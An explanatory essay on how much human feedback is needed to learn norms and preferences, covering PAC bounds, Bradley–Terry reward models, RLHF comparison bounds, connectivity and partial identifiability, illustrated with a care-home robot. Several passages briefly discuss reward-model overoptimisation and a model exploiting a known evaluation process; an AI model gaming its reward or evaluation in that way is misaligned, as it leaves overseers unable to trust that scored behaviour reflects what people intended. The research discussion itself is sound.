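# How much feedback data is needed to learn a norm, and why learning-theory bounds mislead

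## What a sample-size guarantee promises

People teach AI systems norms, preferences and values largely through feedback. A person, called a labeller, compares two chatbot answers, rates one, corrects a robot or demonstrates how to do a task, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its behaviour fits that feedback. Collecting feedback takes money and attention, so developers want to know how little they need. Learning theory, the part of computer science that studies what a learner can infer from a limited number of examples, has offered formulas for that amount since the 1980s. The formulas are correct, but it is less clear whether they apply to human values, because they rest on assumptions that people's judgements often violate.

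*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to learn, on the first day, where to walk without disturbing the residents, when the television channel may change and how people line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, so the newcomer learns them from what others do and from the corrections and disapproving looks that follow a mistake. A care robot in the same home would have to learn them the same way. Each rule is a norm, which means that it sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted, and that the people in the home hold one another to it. Suppose the robot does one thing after another, and each time a resident's reaction shows whether that was allowed. How many reactions does the robot need to learn these norms?

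### Counting the candidate rules

The standard answer assumes that the robot's designers fix the set of rules it can consider before it sees any reactions. Theorists call this set the hypothesis class and write it as H. The robot rules out every rule that contradicts a reaction it has seen, and acts on any rule that remains. The designers also choose two tolerances. The first, ε, is the share of future cases they will allow the robot to judge wrongly. The second, δ, is the chance they will accept that an unlucky set of examples leaves the robot with an error rate above ε. The sample complexity is the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

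Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this kind in 1984, and theorists now call them "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantees. For a finite class, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, any surviving rule meets the standard once the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm.

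*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) goes through the short proof line by line. If ε and δ are both 0.05, a bad rule is one that gives the wrong verdict on more than 5% of cases. Such a rule agrees with a single random example with probability below 0.95, so it agrees with all n independent examples with probability below 0.95ⁿ. At 138 examples, that is less than one in a thousand. If the class holds fifty rules, at most fifty are bad, and the chance that any bad rule agrees with all 138 examples is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which comes to about 4%. Replacing 0.95ⁿ with the slightly larger but more convenient e^(−0.05n), requiring the sum to stay below δ, and solving for n gives the formula. The proof uses the number of rules but not their content.

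Here is what the count does to the answer, with ε and δ still at 0.05.

| What the robot treats as possible | Rules in the class | Bits needed to name one rule | Examples the bound asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty listed norms | 50 | 5.6 | about 138 |
| Any conjunction over 30 yes/no features | 3³⁰, or 206 trillion | 48 | about 720 |
| Any rule whatever over those features | 2 to the power 2³⁰ | 1.07 billion | about 15 billion |

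A conjunction is a rule such as "changing the channel is allowed if the news has ended, and nobody is watching, and it is not Sunday". It can require, forbid or ignore each of the thirty features, so there are 3³⁰ possible conjunctions. Thirty features distinguish about 1.07 billion situations, and a rule in the last row can allow or forbid each one separately. In *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Mohri works out both class sizes and notes that the class of all rules needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features.

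The fourth column can be worked out from the third. At these settings the robot needs sixty examples for its 95% confidence, plus about fourteen for every bit it takes to single out one rule from the class. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only 78 examples. Improving accuracy takes more, since halving ε doubles the total. Both effects are far smaller than the step from the second row to the third, which multiplies the requirement by about twenty million even though the rows differ only in what the robot assumed beforehand.

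The bound of 15 billion examples is loose, at fourteen times the number of possible situations, but a robot that has to be ready for any rule would still need hundreds of millions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem that applies to any learning algorithm given fewer than about 537 million examples, which is half the number of possible cases. For every such algorithm, there is some rule and some mix of cases on which it has at least a one in seven chance of ending up wrong at least one time in eight. Intuitively, if any rule is possible, the verdicts on the cases the robot has seen carry no information about the others.

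*Theoretical Machine Learning* (Schapire and Cofer, 2018) describes a classroom exercise in which Schapire asked his students to write down a 0 or a 1 for each whole number from 1 to 30. He then scored their answers against "correct" labels generated by coin flips, using the first ten numbers as training data and the next ten as the test. The best student got 20% of the training labels and 40% of the test labels wrong. With a thousand students, somebody would probably have matched all ten training labels, but would still have been guessing on the test. In the same way, some rule in a large hypothesis class will fit a small sample by luck.

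The number of reactions the robot needs depends on how far its designers have narrowed down the possible norms before it meets anyone.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The size of the class appears in the formula, but the guarantee depends on five other assumptions that do not.

- The examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each comes separately from one fixed mix of situations. In the home, one bad-tempered afternoon can produce twenty reactions that carry about as much information as one.
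- The target stays still. The residents hold the robot to the same norm in March as they did in January.
- The true norm is in the class, an assumption that theorists call realizability. If the real rule about the television depends on whose birthday it is, and none of the fifty norms mentions birthdays, the robot cannot learn it.
- The labels mean what the learner takes them to mean. In the theorem a label simply is the true rule's verdict. A frown in the common room may be a verdict on the robot or on the soup.
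- The test uses the same distribution as the training. A robot that learned on day shifts comes with a promise about day shifts.

Learning theorists adopted these conditions for good reasons. Servedio defends the requirement that training and test data match with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah. Nobody should expect what it learned to hold in a rainforest. He also points out that learning is impossible without some regularity. Problems arise when people quote the sample size without the conditions.

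Without realizability, the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect, the robot can no longer eliminate a rule for a single mistake. It has to compare error rates, which takes many more examples because the requirement grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For fifty candidate norms, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bound for this case is about 6,100 examples, up from 138. The guarantee is also weaker, since the robot is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, which may be poor.

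*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out a gap that remains even when all five assumptions hold. A PAC guarantee ties performance on the sample to expected performance under the same error measure and the same distribution, but it does not establish that low error on that measure is what anybody wanted. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. One model predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another but handles rare hazards much worse. The first model still gets the better average score because hazards are so rare. No amount of extra data corrects this, because the problem is in how the models are scored.

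They propose splitting the intention into many separate requirements, each with its own data and passing mark, and testing the system on requirements it did not see in training. This seems sensible, but it raises the question of how many requirements are needed, as well as how many examples. Their simplest procedure for estimating how far success on the training requirements overstates success in general, run at the same 0.05 settings, needs about 14,000 new requirements with twenty examples of each. The method also needs requirements that represent what people want, and they say that writing these remains an open problem.

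### From verdicts to comparisons

The residents' reactions are yes-or-no verdicts. Feedback for language models usually takes the form of comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a consistent score on either. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

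P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Developers train a neural network to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is called a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then use the reward model's scores in place of labellers' judgments to train another model.

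Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that the many results on how much data this method needs assume that true scores exist, which is again the realizability assumption. A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the choices do not fit the model, training converges on the nearest pattern that does, where "nearest" gives most weight to the pairs that labellers saw most often. More data then makes the developers surer of an approximation that depends partly on which pairs they chose to show.

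Counting rules can also greatly overestimate how much data a reward model needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest a rough estimate for any rule that a computer stores as a list of 64-bit numbers, which treats every possible setting of the numbers as a separate rule. For a small network of 0.6 billion parameters, with ε at 0.05, that gives around 30 trillion examples. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of that size on at most 300,000 comparisons and got useful scores from them. The two figures are compatible because the bound gives a number of examples that is enough even for the worst possible rule and mix of cases, while a network already trained on a great deal of text starts out favoring some rules over others. For the systems people now build, the simple bound therefore gives no usable estimate, since it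 can be far too high, as it is here, and can also be far too low when an assumption fails.

### Hilton's question

Developers still have to plan, even if the formula cannot settle how much data they need. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Jacob Hilton (2022) argued that the answer should shape their priorities well before anyone knows it exactly. By alignment data he meant feedback that is meant to make training favour a system that does what people intend over one that does not. Researchers worried, with reason, about errors on tasks too hard for a human to judge. Hilton argued that errors made by tired or careless labellers could do just as much damage.

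The way to prevent dull errors depends on how much data is needed. If a lot is needed, developers have to delegate the labelling, so they need ways to choose and train labellers, check their work, design interfaces that reduce slips, and catch anyone who plants errors on purpose. One reader of the post cited Google, which employs thousands of raters to judge search results and trains them on a 200-page handbook. If only a little is needed, people can examine every example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing them. Hilton expected that in practice there would be a mixture of a lot of rough data and a little careful data.

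He thought models might need less data for several reasons. Larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Data quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training. Models might do most of the reasoning about what is good for people by themselves, and need human data only to point them at the result. In the extreme case, the instruction "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a model that already understands exactly what it means.

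Reinforcement learning gets little information from each reward, and systems that started from scratch needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Models of any size should still need some minimum number of examples. Schemes that rely on models for most of the judgement might not work, or might fail in ways that nobody has checked. A model that has full information about the evaluation process may be more likely to exploit it. As models take on harder and more specialised work, the description of how people want them to behave may get longer.

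The strongest item on Hilton's first list, "be intent aligned", follows the logic of the finite-class bound. If pretraining has cut the serious candidates to a handful, a few bits of feedback will pick out the right one. The argument does not show that the feedback can tell the candidates apart. "Do what people intend" and "do what the labeller will approve of" agree on every example that the labeller judges correctly, so no number of those examples can separate them. Another reader made the related objection that many policies, some good and some bad, fit any given set of training data equally well. Hilton agreed that good data does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere but treated that as a separate problem.

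In the discussion, one reader hoped to keep the requirement under a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton replied that recent uses of RLHF had already taken thousands of hours, and that developers would probably accept spending 1% or more of their total training costs on alignment, enough to pay for over a hundred times as much data. He also suspected that the eventual need would be small. Neither offered a calculation, and it is hard to see how they could have without first saying what the model already knows.

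### Four questions for a claim of data efficiency

Researchers regularly report that a system has learned some value from surprisingly few examples. Four questions help to establish what it learned.

A language model may learn a norm from few examples because it already knows the norm. It has read a great deal about queueing, so fifty examples of good queueing may only indicate which familiar rule applies. In the bound's terms, the model started with a short list of candidate rules. This usefully reduces the number of examples needed, but it is little evidence of how the same model would cope in a home with a rule it has never come across. For this reason, Li and colleagues made the fifty norms in their test arbitrary.

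Researchers commonly set aside part of their data, train on the rest and report the error on the part they kept back. This tests only what a PAC guarantee covers. To support a claim that the system has learned a value, researchers need results out of distribution, on situations unlike those in the training data, such as the night shift or a resident who cannot speak.

A reward model can also pass every test on ordinary answers and still fail once a system is optimised against it. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates, which may be unlike anything the labellers judged (theorists call this a problem of coverage). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually worsens performance on the true objective. Aouad and colleagues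 later analysed the effect of data quantity and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training has moved the system from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40%, and pushing K well past log M risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. In both sets of experiments, a large reward model supplied the labels in place of a human. This made the measurements feasible, but it also meant that the simulated human's preferences were perfectly consistent.

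Real labellers disagree with each other and change their minds. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists reasons a fixed score misrepresents preferences: they drift during and after labelling, they depend on context and on how the choice is framed, and they have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. The finite-class bound is the same for a thousand labels from one resident on a single afternoon as for a thousand from forty residents over a year, even though there may be no single rule for the robot to find in the second set.

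## Theory: how many comparisons the bounds ask for

Counting rules gives no usable figure for a reward model, so theorists who study human feedback usually assume that a labeller's judgement depends on a fixed list of features, and work out how many comparisons it takes to learn the weight of each one. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a bound of this kind, which several later papers have tried to improve.

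### The bound, symbol by symbol

Suppose the care robot describes each action it might take with d numbers, called features, such as how loud the action is, how close the robot comes to a resident and whether it enters a bedroom. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to recover the weights, which represent what the labeller cares about, from choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

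The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With a linear reward this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features, so a computer can find the best-fitting weights reliably. The bound limits how far those fitted weights are from the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

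Here n is the number of comparisons, and δ is again the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. L is the maximum length of a feature vector and B is the maximum length of the weight vector, so every score lies between −LB and LB. C is the same constant for every problem. The analyst chooses λ, which is usually small.

γ, which measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case, affects the number of comparisons required more than any other symbol in the bound. When two options have similar scores, labellers' choices split fairly evenly, and a small change in the gap between the scores shifts the split noticeably. But an option that leads by five points wins 99.3% of the time and one that leads by six wins 99.8%, so telling those leads apart takes a great many comparisons. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. It is at most 0.25, and at a gap of five it is below 0.007.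 The proof divides the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), by this slope.

With λ near zero, the error on the left of the formula is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap across the pairs that labellers judged, not the plain distance between two sets of weights. No bound could cover much more than that. If both options in every pair had the robot entering a bedroom, the feature for entering would cancel when the learner subtracted one option from the other, and any weight for it would fit the data equally well. A larger λ makes the error measure include directions in weight space that the comparisons don't test, but it also raises the bound through the term λB².

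Suppose d is 4,096, the width of the last hidden layer in the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose also that δ is 0.05, C is 1, λ is near zero and the target error is 0.1. An error of that size in a score gap changes the predicted probability of a choice by at most 2.5 percentage points. Solving for n gives about 409,900/γ², which is about 10.6 million comparisons if LB is 1 and about 9.3 billion if LB is 5. Here too, higher confidence adds little to the count, since δ contributes only 3 of the 4,099 in the numerator, while halving the target error quadruples the count.

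These figures show how the number of comparisons needed scales and are not predictions. Nobody knows C, and the number grows with its square, so a C of 10 would multiply both figures by a hundred.

Even the scaling depends on whether the exponents contain LB or 2LB. The lemma states LB, but its proof uses 2LB, which is the safer choice because two scores that each lie within LB of zero can differ by 2LB. Using 2LB raises the two counts to 37 million and 200 trillion. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) tightened the analysis so that n grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ². The last column below applies their improvement to the same example, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

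| Largest possible score, LB | Lemma as stated | With 2LB, as in the proof | With 2LB and 1/γ instead of 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 million | 37 million | 3.9 million |
| 3 | 201 million | 67 billion | 166 million |
| 5 | 9.3 billion | 200 trillion | 9.0 billion |

In the bottom row, the two right-hand figures differ by a factor of 22,000, although the labellers and their choices are exactly the same.

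An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues is close to the example. They kept a version of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and trained only a linear reward on its last-layer features, using 10,000 comparisons. Their best reward model ordered 82% of test pairs correctly. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by about 11 points on average, which would put the experiment slightly beyond the bottom row of the table.

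Part of the discrepancy arises because putting two answers in the right order is easier than estimating the gap between them. Another likely reason is that real answers vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a small part of the available space. They also prove that, for some problems, no method can bring the shortfall in reward below a constant times √(d/n), so tighter mathematics could not remove the dependence on d in general.

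### When more comparisons do not improve behaviour

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs that labellers judged and still lead a system to act badly. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-option example, which can be adapted to the care home. The robot can enter a bedroom or stay outside, and either way it can announce itself or keep quiet. Entering has a true weight of −1 and announcing has a true weight of 0.1. The best option is therefore to stay outside and announce itself, which scores 0.1. Entering scores −0.9 with an announcement and −1 without one.

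Suppose that residents compare the two ways of entering n − 1 times, and compare entering quietly with staying outside quietly only once. In that one comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 27% chance that the resident picks entering. If that happens, the fitted weight for entering is positive, and none of the other comparisons can correct it. A "greedy" robot, which always takes the option with the highest fitted score, then walks into the bedroom and loses at least one point. Its average loss over all possible samples is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error on judged pairs fell as the bound requires, but the greedy choices remained poor.

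This example is contrived, because only one comparison ever bears on the weight that matters. If even a small fixed share of the comparisons had involved staying outside, the failure would have faded as n grew. The result is a warning about situations that are almost absent from the data, where adding more of the same data does not help.

They propose pessimism as the fix. The learner keeps every set of weights within the bound's distance of the best fit, instead of the best fit alone. It gives each action the lowest score that any of those sets would assign, then takes the action with the highest resulting score. Entering the bedroom scores badly because a single comparison leaves its weight almost unconstrained. Announcing from outside scores well because n − 1 comparisons have measured its weight. The pessimistic robot's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and in the simulations it approached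 zero.

The guarantee for a pessimistic learner holds only if the comparisons cover the features of the best behaviour well. This requirement is fairly weak, because the comparisons can cover bad behaviour poorly. The learner avoids behaviour whose value is uncertain.

The method is hard to apply exactly. The distance that defines the plausible weights contains the unknown C, so someone has to tune it, and searching through all the plausible weights of a neural network is impractical. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during training, and Zhu and colleagues offer their theorem as a reason this works. They also link the greedy failure to the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

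### Bounds that nobody can compute

To use a bound for planning, a developer has to put numbers into it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is impossible for many published bounds. Some depend on the complexity of the class of reward functions, which is unknown for most neural networks. Others measure coverage by comparing every reward function in the class with the true reward and taking the worst case, which requires knowing the reward the developer is trying to learn.

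Other bounds contain terms that do not shrink as data accumulates. For example, Zhu and colleagues' extension of their bound to nonlinear rewards has a term for how sharply the reward curves as its parameters change, and that term would remain even after infinitely many comparisons. They acknowledged this and left the problem open.

Chen and colleagues use the fitted parameters, which the developer has, in place of the true ones. For each judged pair, they calculate how the predicted score gap would change if each parameter moved slightly. They combine the results into a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue, α, measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least. When α is above zero, the error shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that the true reward is in the class, the reward function is smooth and the parameters stay within a small enough region. When α is zero, the bound gives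 no guarantee, and they argue that the earlier bounds are then meaningless as well. They also describe a case with a linear reward and a pessimistic learner where there is still no useful guarantee.

This makes the bound easier to compute but limits it to small models. Each comparison can add only one direction to the matrix, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. Aouad and colleagues' reward models had at least 2,000 parameters for every comparison, so a bound on all the parameters would guarantee nothing. A developer who trains only a last layer with 4,096 weights could in principle get a positive α from a few thousand well-chosen comparisons.

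### Margin and connectivity

Developers mostly need reward models to rank answers correctly. Pukdee and colleagues analyse this task directly and find that two properties of the data determine how quickly a model can learn it.

The margin is the true score gap between two answers. An estimation error reverses their order only if it is larger than the margin, so a reward model can be quite inaccurate and still rank well-separated answers correctly. Connectivity depends on which answers labellers compare with each other. To calculate it, one looks for two reward functions that nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree as much as possible on the test cases. If they disagree widely, connectivity is low, because the training data fits both functions almost equally well. For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the comparisons, much like Chen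 and colleagues' α. For a plain ranking of separate items, it is zero if the items form two groups and nobody compares an item in one group with an item in the other.

Pukdee and colleagues computed connectivity for four real datasets. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset and tested all four models on the same questions from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. A separate reward model supplied the test labels.

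| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Every row used the same number of comparisons, so any formula that depends only on n and d would give all four the same figure. The two datasets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity to general questions and did worst. But PKU-SafeRLHF scored a little higher than HH-RLHF, despite having by far the lowest connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. Training on UltraFeedback would also be expected to help with a test drawn from UltraFeedback. In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high.

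In the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues also measured what happens when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails and fitting converges on the nearest pattern that satisfies it. They simulated one set of preferences that fits the model and another that does not, both with the same nearest pattern, and increased the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probability of a choice fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8 when the assumption held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when it failed, even though the learner approached the nearest pattern just as successfully in both cases. Most of the error that remained when the assumption failed came from the model's inability to express the preferences, which more comparisons could not change.

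They also describe data that fits the assumption. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, a "good" one and a "bad" one, some set of Bradley–Terry scores will always reproduce the preferences. The assumption may not hold when somebody made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Corrections are often made this way, as when a resident changes one part of what the robot did.

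### How the requirement grows with the number of values

So far there has been one set of weights to learn. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) study what happens when a model has to learn many values at once through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The values are traits such as risk aversion, and the model has to decide whether it would make a given statement. Each value has one cluster of statements that express it and another of statements that go against it.

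Im and Li's bound on the error rate is 2KQ²e^(−Q/45), where K is the number of values and Q is the number of training examples from each cluster. The exponential shrinks so fast that the examples needed per value grow only with the logarithm of the number of values. For ten values, Im and Li say more than 875 examples per value are needed. Solving the formula for an error of 5% gives about 880 per cluster for ten values, 995 for a hundred and 1,110 for a thousand. The total rises much faster, from about 17,600 examples to 2.2 million, because every value needs its own set.

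The 875 figure has the same weakness as the 10.6 million figure. The error formula holds only with a certain probability. The theorem in the paper's main text, which simplifies a more refined one, gives a lower bound on that probability of 1 − 8KQ^(9/4)e^(−m), where m is at most Q^(3/4)/256. With ten values and 880 examples per cluster, this bound is far below zero, so the simplified theorem guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive only at about 160,000 examples per cluster.

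The logarithmic growth also depends on the values being nearly independent. Im and Li checked this in Llama-3.1-8B, using statements Anthropic had written to represent different personas. Once they removed a component all the statements shared, the directions for different personas were close to perpendicular. They then trained models on between one and sixteen personas. Learning was slower with more personas, as the theory predicts.

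"Diverse" here, however, means only that the data covers many topics. Each cluster has one correct response that everyone agrees on, so the theorem does not cover two residents who want opposite things from the same television and would give contradictory labels to a single cluster. It also assumes, as Im and Li state, that the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements.

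### Choosing which comparisons to collect

If coverage matters more than the raw count, developers should be able to save effort by choosing which comparisons to ask for. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot, with a reward model of only 84 parameters. After 100 comparisons, the reward model ordered 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised that to 77%, while adding the 50 that most increased α raised it to 96%. The simulator's reward function supplied every label, so the labels were perfectly consistent.

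Schlaginhaufen and colleagues select questions in a similar way. Their system first collects a batch of unlabelled pairs of behaviours, then asks about the pairs that would most shrink the overall range of plausible weights. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. Because the questions arrive in batches, several labellers can answer them at once. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, again with automatic labels, the method performed best of the three versions they compared and needed far fewer questions.

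The guarantee does not show this saving. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rounds of training, however carefully the questions are selected. For a simpler version that asks a question in every round, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows with d³. With 4,096 features and a target of 0.1, that comes to at least 27 trillion rounds before constants and logarithms. Selection also relies on labellers answering the chosen questions as dependably as any others, which is doubtful if the most informative questions are hard moral cases on which people waver.

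Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, set out to explain why human feedback can make up less than 1% of the data in some successful reinforcement learning experiments. Their algorithm uses comparisons only to estimate the reward. It then holds that estimate fixed while it trains the policy, which takes many more samples but no further human judgements. This accounts for the small share of human feedback, but the amount of labelling can still be large when the total is very large.

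### What the bounds are good for

The best defence of these bounds is that they can be useful even when their absolute numbers are wrong. An estimate that is a million times too high for every dataset still puts the datasets in the right order, and the formula shows which quantity a developer should try to improve. Chen and colleagues' jump from 77% to 96%, for example, came from a quantity they found in a proof.

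*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) tests this defence in a more practical setting. Developers often have a model generate N answers to a prompt, ask for the best one and pair it with another from the same set. According to the theory, a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the comparisons concentrate on the best answers and neglect those in the middle. A larger N should therefore help when labels are scarce and be less useful, or even harmful, when they are plentiful.

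The simulations matched this prediction. With 8,192 comparisons or more, pairs from sets of two answers gave accuracy at least as high as pairs from larger sets, and at 131,072 comparisons their accuracy was up to ten percentage points higher than that of pairs from sets of eight. On real prompts, only the first half of the prediction held. About 2,000 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as about 8,000 with N = 2, but the larger N never reduced accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this may be because the test covered a narrower range of answers.

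The saving in labels may be smaller than it looks. They estimate that a labeller can find the best of N answers with about log₂N comparisons by running a knockout tournament. A knockout has log₂N rounds, but it takes N − 1 comparisons, which is 15 for a set of 16. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,000 labels would require about 30,000 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,000 they replace. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best answer at a glance, as they might with images.

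The theory's predictions about which answers to generate held up better. It implies that a reward model learns a wider margin between harmful and acceptable answers when the data includes plenty of mediocre ones, which fall between the two. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers improved accuracy most clearly, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

Using bounds to rank methods is riskier, because a looser proof alone can give a method a worse bound. When labellers rank K answers instead of two, a developer can fit the whole ranking at once or split it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Zhu and colleagues' bound for fitting the whole ranking contains an extra factor of K⁴, which for nine answers would mean 6,561 times as many rankings. Yet they also show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking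 is more efficient. In their simulations it had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine answers than with four.

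## Theory: ambiguity that more data does not remove

The bounds on comparisons describe an error that shrinks as labellers judge more pairs, usually in proportion to 1/√n. Some errors do not shrink with more data. Suppose the evening news ends at seven every night while the care robot is learning when it may change the television channel. Residents object when it changes the channel before seven and never object afterwards. "Wait until the news is over" and "wait until seven" both fit every reaction. On election night the news runs until eight, so at half past seven the first rule forbids changing the channel and the second allows it.

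For fifty candidate norms, the finite-class bound gave a sample size of 138 reactions, but even 138,000 reactions from ordinary evenings would fit both of these rules. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only evenings like those in the sample, and the rules never differ on those. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the rule, meaning that even an unlimited amount would fit more than one.

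*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a limit on how well a learner can do in this position. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same data but call for different actions. A procedure that sees only the data picks the first action with some probability q, which is the same in both worlds. The procedure is right with probability q in one world and at most 1 − q in the other, so however many examples it sees, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

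Asking a resident one question would settle which rule applies, and so would observing reactions on one evening when the bulletin is short. The designers might also have a good reason to drop one rule in advance, and a language model might favour the news rule because of the text it was trained on.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable after infinitely many examples of each common kind of feedback. They grouped together reward functions that would produce identical data. A learner can at best find the right group. They also grouped reward functions by the behaviour each one makes optimal. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every function in a data group makes the same behaviour optimal.

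Some ambiguity is harmless. A reward function might add a point when a robot enters the kitchen and subtract it when the robot leaves. Over any day that starts and ends at the charging station, these extra points cancel. Comparisons between whole days therefore cannot detect them, but they also do not change which day is best. Theorists call this change to a reward function potential shaping.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
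|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors, which are rarer when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping, and rewards for events that cannot happen | Yes |
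| Comparisons without any errors | The scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
| Error-free choices between gambles | Potential shaping, the scale, and rewards for events that cannot happen | Yes |

Labellers who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than labellers who never do, because their error rates show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose residents prefer a hot lunch to a cup of tea, and a cup of tea to a lunch on the floor. If they choose tea over the spilled lunch 73% of the time and the hot lunch over tea 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the spilled lunch a score of 0, tea 1 and the hot lunch 4. A robot that drops half the lunches it carries should still attempt lunch, because its attempts average 2 and tea scores only 1. If the residents never erred, their choices would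 reveal only the order of the outcomes, which also fits scores of 0, 3 and 4, and with those scores the robot should bring tea.

More error-free comparisons between the three outcomes would not separate those cases, however many were collected. Asking residents whether they would choose tea for certain or a coin flip between lunch and a mess would separate them. The alternative is to assume that residents' mistakes follow the logistic curve exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on this assumption.

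A demonstrator who is still learning may reveal less than the table suggests. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best behaviour fades over time. In general, watching such a learner shows only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. A robot needs that ranking when the preferred action is unavailable. An observer can recover more under stronger assumptions about the learner's errors, such as that they follow a Boltzmann model.

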